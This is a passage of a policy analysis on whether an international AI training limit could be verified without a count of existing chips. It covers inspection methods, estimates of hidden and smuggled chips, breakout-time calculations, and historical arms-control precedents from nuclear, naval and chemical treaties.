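Baker and colleagues group all these methods into six layers. Each, they say, could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a failure in one wouldn't necessarily let a violation through. Three layers are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-running. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which depend on people.

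None of the three technical layers is at that stage. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that operators could get around all of them until research and construction had made substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they are. A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, and the published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, which makes a leak less likely.

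Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation under an agreement implemented at that time, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could analyse each other's confidential information.

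Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice. The two assessments are closer than they look, because Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and spy agencies would use AI for secret work and that the rules would have to cover that work without exposing the secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology if governments have the political will to grant it. How soon verification could start therefore depends largely on how much each side is willing to show the other.

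### Opening up the companies

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Choussat and Khoja take this trade about as far as it can go. Their plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, would put inspectors inside frontier companies with read-only access to everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

Most of the necessary records already exist. Choussat and Khoja report that most AI companies log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute, question the people who submitted them, and have AI systems search the other jobs for anything suspicious. They could then enforce rules that they couldn't check by measuring power use, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without supervision, or a limit on post-training for particular skills.

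The drawback is that a rival government sees almost everything a company knows. Choussat and Khoja's point that states can already steal much of it is unlikely to reassure the companies. Their claim that inspectors could catch unapproved training rests on argument rather than tests. The argument seems fairly strong when a company is following its own government's rules. If the government itself wanted to cheat, it could order the company to falsify the records that inspectors depend on, so inspectors would need physical measurements to check them against.

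*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a less intrusive scheme. Each company would log the chip-hours of every job, with details such as the user, the type of chip and whether the job was for customers or research. It would convert the hours into a common unit, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and separate research that makes models more capable from other research. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research. An outside auditor would check the figures.

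This would suit the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, a restriction cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. The public would see only these shares, but the auditor would see much more.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to manipulate the figures. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% despite that incentive. They worry most about computing power from outside the company and capability research recorded under another heading, both of which can distort the accounts even if nobody intends to lie.

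An error of 6% is small if the aim is to slow research down, but it could hide a lot of training. For a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, it equals the work of 30,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in four days and 10²⁷ in about 13 months. Enforcing a strict ban on training runs would require closer checks on individual jobs as well as the accounts.

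### What a first agreement could check without a national count

Both company-based methods could start without a national register of chips. The governments would agree on a list of companies and data centres, and inspectors would check only those. In the early months, inspectors could use staff interviews, cameras, company logs and power meters on the buildings. Re-running could follow once the two sides had a shared facility, and attestation could come much later, if at all.

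This could give fairly good assurance that well-known companies were obeying a training limit, especially one set at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. It would miss hidden projects, so Choussat and Khoja also want the chipmakers' records.

Inspectors would have to count chips even at the listed sites. A log can look complete and still omit a tenth of the chips, and inspectors will notice only if they know how many chips the building holds. A first agreement can leave out the national count, but it has to include a count at every site where inspectors are meant to verify anything.

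## Can a training limit be checked while existing chips are uncounted?

Inspectors at a listed data centre can catch only the training that happens there. A government that wanted to break a training limit in secret would use chips elsewhere, and the limit would hold only if its rivals could find those chips in time. Their chances depend heavily on where the limit is set. A secret project would need about as many chips as fit in a shipping container to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within four months. Completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would require a site so large that satellite images would probably reveal it.

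### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The search is complete only when inspectors know of every facility that could break the limit.

As governments lower the training threshold to keep up with better methods, it gets harder to monitor known chips, track new ones and find hidden clusters. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive because more owners could break the rules, but it still works. Tracking new chips works as long as nobody can build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is impossible today because the plants are too large and complex. If much cruder chips became good enough, a smaller secret factory might be feasible. It would still be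 bigger and easier to find than the clusters inspectors would be looking for by then, so the search for clusters would fail before the control of factories did.

The search gets harder partly because there are many more small sites to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that in 2023 the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hundred H100-equivalents draw roughly 0.1 megawatts.

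Koopmanschap and Barten's one-off search would also never end if a first agreement ignored new chips as well as old ones.

### How many chips there are, and how many anyone can place

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on chip sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to other owners, including smaller known companies and some unidentified ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

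Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were probably in operation, and its *AI Chip Owners* measures ownership in the same unit. Inspectors would have to look for fewer physical chips than the figures suggest, because some chips are more powerful than an H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that ratio, hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would mean hiding only 40,000 chips.

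Those shipments also show that the 20.2 million figure is out of date. Epoch AI's list of known AI data centres allows a rough newer estimate. It covers 99 sites whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so if the others are similar, the 99 sites hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's share of the world's operating AI capacity at 46% on 3 December 2026, which implies a world total of about 37 million. The 90% interval for that share is 30% to 79%, so the total could be from 22 million to 57 million.

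In July, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that 15% of capacity had been located. By September the share was 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The older figure evidently reflected how much researchers had searched, and a small organisation working mostly from public sources has since nearly tripled it. But most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish building permits. A search in a less open country would probably go more slowly.

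Public estimates of chip production are far too rough to reveal hidden chips by subtracting the number located from the number produced. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. They also leave out smaller manufacturers and don't subtract chips that owners have retired. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of the 20.2 million, well within the error. Inspectors would need the chipmakers' own shipping records, and even these show only where a chip first went.

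### Smuggled chips

Some chips are no longer with their recorded buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports together describe nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. To account for undetected cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade, most likely about a quarter. It based this guess partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

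Epoch AI also made an estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export-side estimate. The similarity of the two estimates is reassuring, but the dealers' volumes are also very uncertain. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier projected 452,000.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million for China excludes smuggled chips. With those included, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than a third of them acquired illegally. The world total presumably still counts the smuggled chips under their first buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten's ceiling of around a million may therefore be too low, because a chip with a known owner on paper can be somewhere else.

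Epoch AI describes a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and they may not have. Sales records alone would have shown 136,000 chips with a known owner, and the gap appeared only when somebody compared those records with the machines on site.

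Chinese dealers have described orders of 200 or 300 smuggled chips, and one of 2,000. A government that wanted to use these chips for a single large, secret training run would first have to find and gather them, which would take time and involve many people.

### What a search can find

The 10-megawatt limit for satellites comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report four misses, at sites between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail.

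Epoch AI identifies data centres by looking for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. In November it published an estimate that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In September 2024 a site the size of Horinger would have been the largest in the world by Epoch AI's estimates.

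This is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large Chinese site once they know about it, but finding an unknown site is harder. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit, then uses images to confirm the location. Its researchers warn that they may miss obscure sites below 100 megawatts, which could hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at today's ratio of computing capacity to power. Some standard Amazon buildings contain tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

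All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Electricity records add some independent evidence. A data centre draws a large, steady amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and the United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Power data can therefore narrow a list of suspicious buildings but can't show which one contains AI chips. Inspectors can collect satellite images without a government's permission, but they need local utilities' records to get power data, and a government that was cheating would have every reason to withhold or alter those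 records.

Sales records and whistleblowers are more useful than satellites for small sites. Scher and colleagues, who rate the methods one country could use to check another, consider satellites very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but only somewhat useful at 1,000. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. These ratings are judgements, and no one has tested them against a government that was hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and produce fewer documents.

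An agreement that limits only training also lets a government legally keep any number of undeclared chips. If states had to declare their chips, an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, and a technician who had seen the building could report it. Under a training limit alone, the technician would have to know what the chips were computing, and a satellite image of an unknown data centre would not prove a violation. The agreement would at least have to include a right to inspect such sites when somebody found them.

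### How quickly hidden chips could break a limit

Breakout time is how long a party would need to complete a banned training run with chips outside monitoring:

breakout time = compute for the banned run ÷ (hidden chips × useful operations per second per chip)

According to Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100-equivalents would take 11.7 days to reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100 would take 117 days. This assumes 8-bit training at about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. MIRI's limit on further training of an existing model is ten times lower, so 100 H100-equivalents would reach it in 11.7 days.

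A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips could match that in 58 days and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ban threshold in the published drafts, in 117 days.

The compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same hidden stock would need 19 months to complete one. A secret project of this size could therefore break any of the proposed limits within four months but would struggle to match the current frontier through raw computing power.

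These times are probably too short for a real project. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the 58 days become almost five months. The calculation also assumes that all the chips work together on one successful run, whereas developers usually need many experiments first and sometimes have to start again. Better algorithms, however, shorten the time needed. A project that could reach Grok 4's abilities with a tenth of the compute would need less than six days under the original assumptions.

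A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips they had been monitoring. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in eight days if all of them worked on one run. Counting chips wouldn't slow such a run. But other governments would know about the breach on the first day, whereas they might learn of a secret run only after it had finished.

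### How complete a count would have to be

The same formula gives the number of chips that a count could afford to miss:

largest tolerable hidden stock = compute for the banned run ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × warning time)

The warning time has to be long enough for intelligence analysts to detect and confirm a violation, and for governments to confront the other side and decide how to respond. The table shows the largest hidden stock of chips that would still leave a year or 90 days of warning. It compares the one-year figure with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China probably had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

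| Ban starts at (FLOP) | Hidden H100-equivalents that need a year | As a share of China's stock | Hidden H100-equivalents that need 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 0.002% | 130 |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | 0.02% | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 0.2% | 13,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 2% | 130,000 |

With a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a count of Chinese chips could miss 32,000, or one in fifty, and still leave a year's warning, even if all the missing chips were in one secret cluster. The count could miss only 32 chips, the number in four ordinary servers, if the ban were at 10²⁴ FLOP, and no national count is likely to be that accurate. China would need a more complete count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones, because 32,000 chips are a much smaller share of the American stock. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022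 ended up in the United States. With a total of 20.2 million chips, 32,000 would be about 0.2% of the American share.

The limits of satellite detection suggest how high the training threshold must be for governments to do without a full chip count. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take a year to reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the ban starts above that level, any single cluster that could break it within a year is large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. If the ban starts lower, inspectors would also need sales records and declarations to find the clusters that satellites are likely to miss. For an interim limit that needs only 90 days' warning, the minimum threshold falls to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

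A two-stage plan looks workable with a training threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, and perhaps with 10²⁶ for a few months. The bans in MIRI's draft and *Building the Pause Button* start at much lower thresholds, so a government could break either ban using uncounted chips.

This result may not hold if a state hides enough chips. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult, would raise the dividing line for a year's warning to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, higher than any proposed ban. Several smaller sites could have the same effect if training across long distances became efficient enough. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

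This protection also weakens as training methods improve. Suppose governments first ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, then lower the threshold so that it always stops models of the same ability. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, the best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the threshold would drop below 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about six months. If it falls threefold a year, this would take a little over a year. Restrictions on research might slow the decline, but under these assumptions a high threshold makes up for a missing chip count for only about six months to a little over a year.

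### A pause designed around breakout time

A secret project could break the legal limit before it endangered the world. MIRI set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a margin. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents would break MIRI's rule in 12 days but need 32 years to produce that model. A low threshold makes small violations much harder to catch, but many of them may not matter. Knowing how long a secret project would need to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous model would be more useful than knowing how soon it could break the limit.

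Negotiators could start with that period and work backwards. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach. American officials had estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and the deal was meant to lengthen this to at least a year. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, but not because the calculation had failed.

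For AI, governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to go from the best permitted models to, say, a system that could improve itself without human help. They could lengthen this breakout time by allowing each organisation fewer chips or permitting only weaker models. A strong model with few chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice as many chips. If someone published a better training method, the supervising body could tighten either limit.

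The estimates would be much less reliable than they were for uranium. AI models help researchers build their successors, so a project may speed up as it approaches the dangerous level. Negotiators could allow for this by aiming for an estimate of two or three years, in the hope that the real time would be at least one. To get that much time, they might have to ban some existing models. Barnett points out that such a ban is very hard to verify, because weights are easy to copy and no government could prove it had deleted every copy. Dismantling both the existing chips and the factories that make them would be more drastic, but Scher and colleagues say a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough hardware for superintelligence.

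The Iranian precedent also gives little support to leaving chips uncounted. Officials could calculate the one-year breakout time because inspectors had counted the centrifuges and measured the uranium, and the figure covered only the equipment they knew about. To guard against secret plants, inspectors also monitored the supply of uranium and the production of centrifuge parts, which is closer to tracking AI chips from the factory than to leaving them uncounted.

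Without a similar count, each government would have to guess its rival's hidden stock, and a cautious one would plan for the highest plausible figure. Estimates of smuggled chips alone range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If China could gather all of them in one place, a 10²⁷ FLOP run could take between one and six weeks.

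## Did earlier treaties that left stocks out lead to a second treaty?

In the best-known arms control cases where governments settled the easier part first, a second agreement usually followed, but it took 7 to 33 years. Meanwhile, countries shifted their arms race to whatever the first agreement had left out. An AI agreement probably couldn't wait that long for its second stage, because a high compute threshold may make up for the missing chip count for only a little more than a year.

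The nearest equivalent to an uncounted stock of chips is probably the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the nuclear powers accumulated during the Cold War. Governments have been trying since 1993 to negotiate a treaty banning further production, and many of them are content to deal with the existing material later. They have not yet agreed on any article of the treaty.

### The fissile material cut-off treaty

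Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Making them is the hardest part of building a bomb. In September 1993, President Clinton proposed a worldwide ban on producing them for weapons, and in December the UN General Assembly called for a treaty. The job of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus.

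Members of the Conference on Disarmament disagreed from the start about existing stocks of fissile material. In *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, Shannon (1995) wrote that some delegations wanted to discuss only future production, some wanted to include past production, and others also wanted to discuss how states managed their material. He got them to agree on a mandate by leaving the question open. The mandate mentions only a ban on production, but Shannon noted in his report that any delegation could raise the other issues once talks began.

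Supporters of a narrow mandate reasoned much as supporters of a two-stage AI agreement do now. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, they wanted to cap military production in the five recognised nuclear powers and introduce some checks in India, Israel and Pakistan. They expected this to build confidence for further measures.

The compromise produced a mandate but no treaty. The Conference did not set up a negotiating committee until August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and the committee lapsed when that year's session ended. Rauf (1999) wrote that the mandate had not advanced beyond the compromise of March 1995 and that delegations had resolved none of their main differences. In 2004 the United States said that nobody could effectively verify such a treaty. President Obama reversed that position in 2009. In May of that year,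 the Conference agreed to start negotiations on Shannon's terms, but Pakistan blocked the plan before talks began.

Pakistan mainly objects that a production ban would make India's advantage permanent. In 2014 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, also complained that the United States and other suppliers had lifted nuclear trade restrictions on India but not on Pakistan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). Pakistan's position paper, *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015), argues that the treaty's keenest supporters already have far more material than they need and have stopped making more, so a ban that left out stocks would be "cost-free" for them. Governments also disagree on the treaty's name, and those that want it to cover stocks tend to leave out the word "cut-off", according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material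 (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*.

How far Pakistan is behind India depends on what counts as a stock. *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (Podvig, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, estimates that India has 0.7 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons and Pakistan has 0.5 tonnes. Pakistan also has about 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, while India's is probably for submarine reactors. But India has about 9 more tonnes of plutonium from power reactors. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to use this plutonium directly in weapons, although it could fuel a reactor that produces weapons-grade plutonium. Governments counting AI chips would have a similar disagreement over whether to include chips designed only to run models.

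Delay has also given Pakistan time to produce more plutonium. Its four plutonium reactors can make up to 40 kilograms a year, so a decade could add up to 400 kilograms, almost as much as its present stock. India and Pakistan were still producing plutonium for weapons in 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

Even Pakistan's 2015 proposal would leave the material inside warheads alone until states negotiated a general ban on nuclear weapons. It would reduce the material that states hold for future warheads in a way that evens out regional differences, and it would put surplus material under inspection.

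### Thirty years of an informal cut-off

The five recognised nuclear powers stopped producing fissile material for weapons between the late 1980s and early 1990s. Four of them announced this formally, and China is thought to have stopped too. The halt works as an informal first agreement, so it offers some evidence of whether ending production leads by itself to a count of existing stocks.

After three decades, only the United States and the United Kingdom have declared the size of their military stocks. China used to publish annual figures for its civilian plutonium but stopped in 2017, shortly after it opened its first civilian reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. In 2023 the General Assembly called on states with fissile material for weapons to be more open with each other. Five countries, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, voted against that paragraph.

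Stocks nevertheless fell a great deal. Podvig reports that Russia turned about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into reactor fuel under an agreement with the United States, and that the United States eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of its own. Neither country had to declare its whole stock first, because each chose an amount it no longer needed. This approach suits a government with far more material than it wants, and no government currently sees its AI chips that way. A later agreement, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, effectively ended when Russia suspended its part in 2016.

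Podvig concludes from this history that states will probably eliminate their stocks in the same way whether or not the treaty covers them, either voluntarily or under separate disarmament agreements. A production ban could help by creating the procedures and institutions for this. Inspectors would need ways to make sure that new civilian material didn't end up in weapons, and they could later apply these to old material. He still thinks a declaration of stocks would make the treaty much more effective, because it would provide a baseline for later reductions.

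Opponents of leaving stocks out worry that countries without nuclear weapons, having accepted the production ban, would have nothing left to trade for disarmament. They point to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but accepted no deadline. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported in May that the treaty's members had failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review.

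The cut-off treaty is no closer. Pakistan (2025) told the General Assembly that a treaty covering only future production would be "a non-starter" and that the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility". In August 2026 Pakistan took over the Conference's rotating presidency (Arab News' *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization* (2026)). Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, used his first speech to defend the Conference's procedures, saying the Conference isn't to blame when its members can't agree (APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)).

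Here, the unsettled question of stocks helped to prevent the first agreement, whereas people who fear a stall usually imagine governments concluding the first and then neglecting the second. Pakistan expected a production ban to leave it worse off and had no reason to believe that a later agreement would correct this. An American–Chinese agreement would not give 65 governments a veto each, but either of the two countries could reason as Pakistan does.

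### Partial treaties that took effect

The table compares five first agreements that governments did conclude. The gap runs from one signature to the next.

| First agreement | What negotiators left out | Where competition continued | Next agreement and gap | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total number of cruisers | Large cruisers | London Naval Treaty, 1930: 8 years | New leaders in Washington and London; pressure on budgets |
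| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Underground tests | Underground tests | Threshold treaty, 1974: 11 years. Full ban, 1996: 33 years | A limit that seismographs could check; later, the end of the Cold War |
| SALT Interim Agreement, 1972 | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile | Missiles with several warheads | SALT II, 1979: 7 years. START I, 1991: 19 years | A common ceiling for both sides; later, Soviet acceptance of inspectors |
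| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons; also secret Soviet biological work | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993: 21 years | Soviet acceptance of inspectors; alarm about Iraq |
| US–North Korea Agreed Framework, 1994 | An account of plutonium already produced | Uranium enrichment | None; collapsed after 8 years | – |

The **test ban** is the closest precedent for a training limit because it restricted an activity. Verifying a ban on underground tests required on-site inspections because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

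Negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the text in less than two weeks in Moscow. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban ended most radioactive fallout, which was an important achievement, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct more than a thousand tests underground. With less fallout, the public also had less reason to demand a complete ban. In the preamble, the parties promised to keep negotiating towards one but set no date.

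In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each could estimate the size of the other's larger explosions from seismic records, just as satellites could help check a limit on AI training if the threshold were high enough. Even so, the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and the United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

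Supporters of a two-stage plan could find a stronger precedent in the 1972 Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building more silos for intercontinental missiles, but the text didn't give the number each already had. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither needed a declaration. Seven years later, in SALT II, the two governments exchanged agreed figures for their long-range weapons. A limit checked from a distance had led to a declaration, much as the two-stage plan would require.

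In the interval, though, both countries added warheads that the Interim Agreement didn't limit. The United States had begun to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile in 1970 and didn't want to give up its lead. By the middle of the decade, 550 American Minuteman III missiles could carry 1,650 warheads but still counted as 550 launchers. The Soviet Union soon had missiles of the same kind, many of them larger. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like.

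The Interim Agreement was supposed to last five years, and both sides had promised to negotiate a replacement. It expired in 1977 without one, but they said they would continue to observe it. They signed SALT II in 1979, but Soviet troops then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved the treaty. START I, signed in 1991, finally required both detailed declarations of deployed weapons and regular inspections. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted foreign inspectors, whom earlier Soviet leaders had tended to regard as spies.

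None of these agreements required either country to account for all the warheads it kept in storage. The last successor to START I expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five main naval powers agreed to scrap many of their existing battleships, which the treaty listed by name, and set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese battle fleets. They limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies promptly began building cruisers up to those limits.

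A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for cruisers. Britain wanted about 70, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States wanted fewer but larger ships. In 1929 the American Congress approved 15 more large cruisers, and Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald came to power wanting a deal. Britain reduced its requirement to 50. The London treaty of 1930 then allowed the United States 18 large cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

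The Washington treaty was the most successful of the partial treaties, since its successor filled the main gap within eight years and took effect. But each country already knew how many cruisers the others had, so the talks could concentrate on how many each should be allowed. A second agreement on AI chips would have to settle both the numbers and the access needed to check them. The naval limits also didn't last long. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and by 1937 it had no treaty limits on its fleet.

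### Agreements that began with a declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then to destroy them under inspection. States declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline in the treaty. None of the partial treaties eliminated as much of what it covered.

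Governments separated biological from chemical weapons around 1970 because a ban on biological weapons looked easier. The 1972 biological weapons convention committed them to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, but a treaty on those took another 21 years. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest chemical stocks, agreed in 1989 to exchange data about them and arrange visits, more than three years before the treaty opened for signature. The two main holders therefore exchanged data privately before all treaty members had to declare their stocks.

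Some declarations were wrong. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Albania found a forgotten stock and declared it in 2003. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, but inspectors kept finding evidence of chemicals and sites it had left out, and they later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors could compare a declaration with what they found, but a determined government could still lie.

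Two nuclear cases show how much depends on a state's reasons for declaring its stocks. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. That autumn it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to reconstruct how much uranium it had made. After about two years, they reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete. President de Klerk didn't publicly admit to the bombs until March 1993, but his government wanted to prove they were gone and gave inspectors extensive access.

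North Korea submitted its first inventory in May 1992 and said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Samples from the plant suggested several operations over a number of years. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that might contain waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Checking the inventory had exposed a false statement within about a year, but inspectors still couldn't establish how much plutonium North Korea had.

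The United States then negotiated the closest historical match for the two-stage plan, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. American officials chose to stop further plutonium production first and account for the old plutonium later. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon while IAEA inspectors watched. It didn't have to resolve the questions about its past production until an American-led group had completed a large part of two new power reactors for it.

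The freeze held for eight years, during which North Korea could otherwise have made enough plutonium for many bombs. But construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule, which repeatedly delayed the full accounting. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which needs neither a reactor nor plutonium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a bomb in 2006. Delaying the accounting brought a valuable pause in plutonium production, but the agreement collapsed before the accounting began.

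### How far chips resemble fissile material

Plutonium and AI chips are both physical goods that few producers can make, and a small error in the total of either can matter a great deal. For its inspections, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. When the United States published its historical plutonium accounts in 1996, the books and the measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes, or 350 times the IAEA's figure. Much of the difference probably came from measurement errors and material stuck in pipes. Chips are easier to count exactly because they come in whole units and many have serial numbers.

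Plutonium's composition changes slowly as it decays, so inspectors could tell that North Korea had separated plutonium at different times. A chip contains no comparable record of the models it has trained.

Chips also lose their usefulness much faster than plutonium. A ten-year-old chip is of little use for frontier AI, but plutonium made in 1960 can still go into a bomb. However, the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades.

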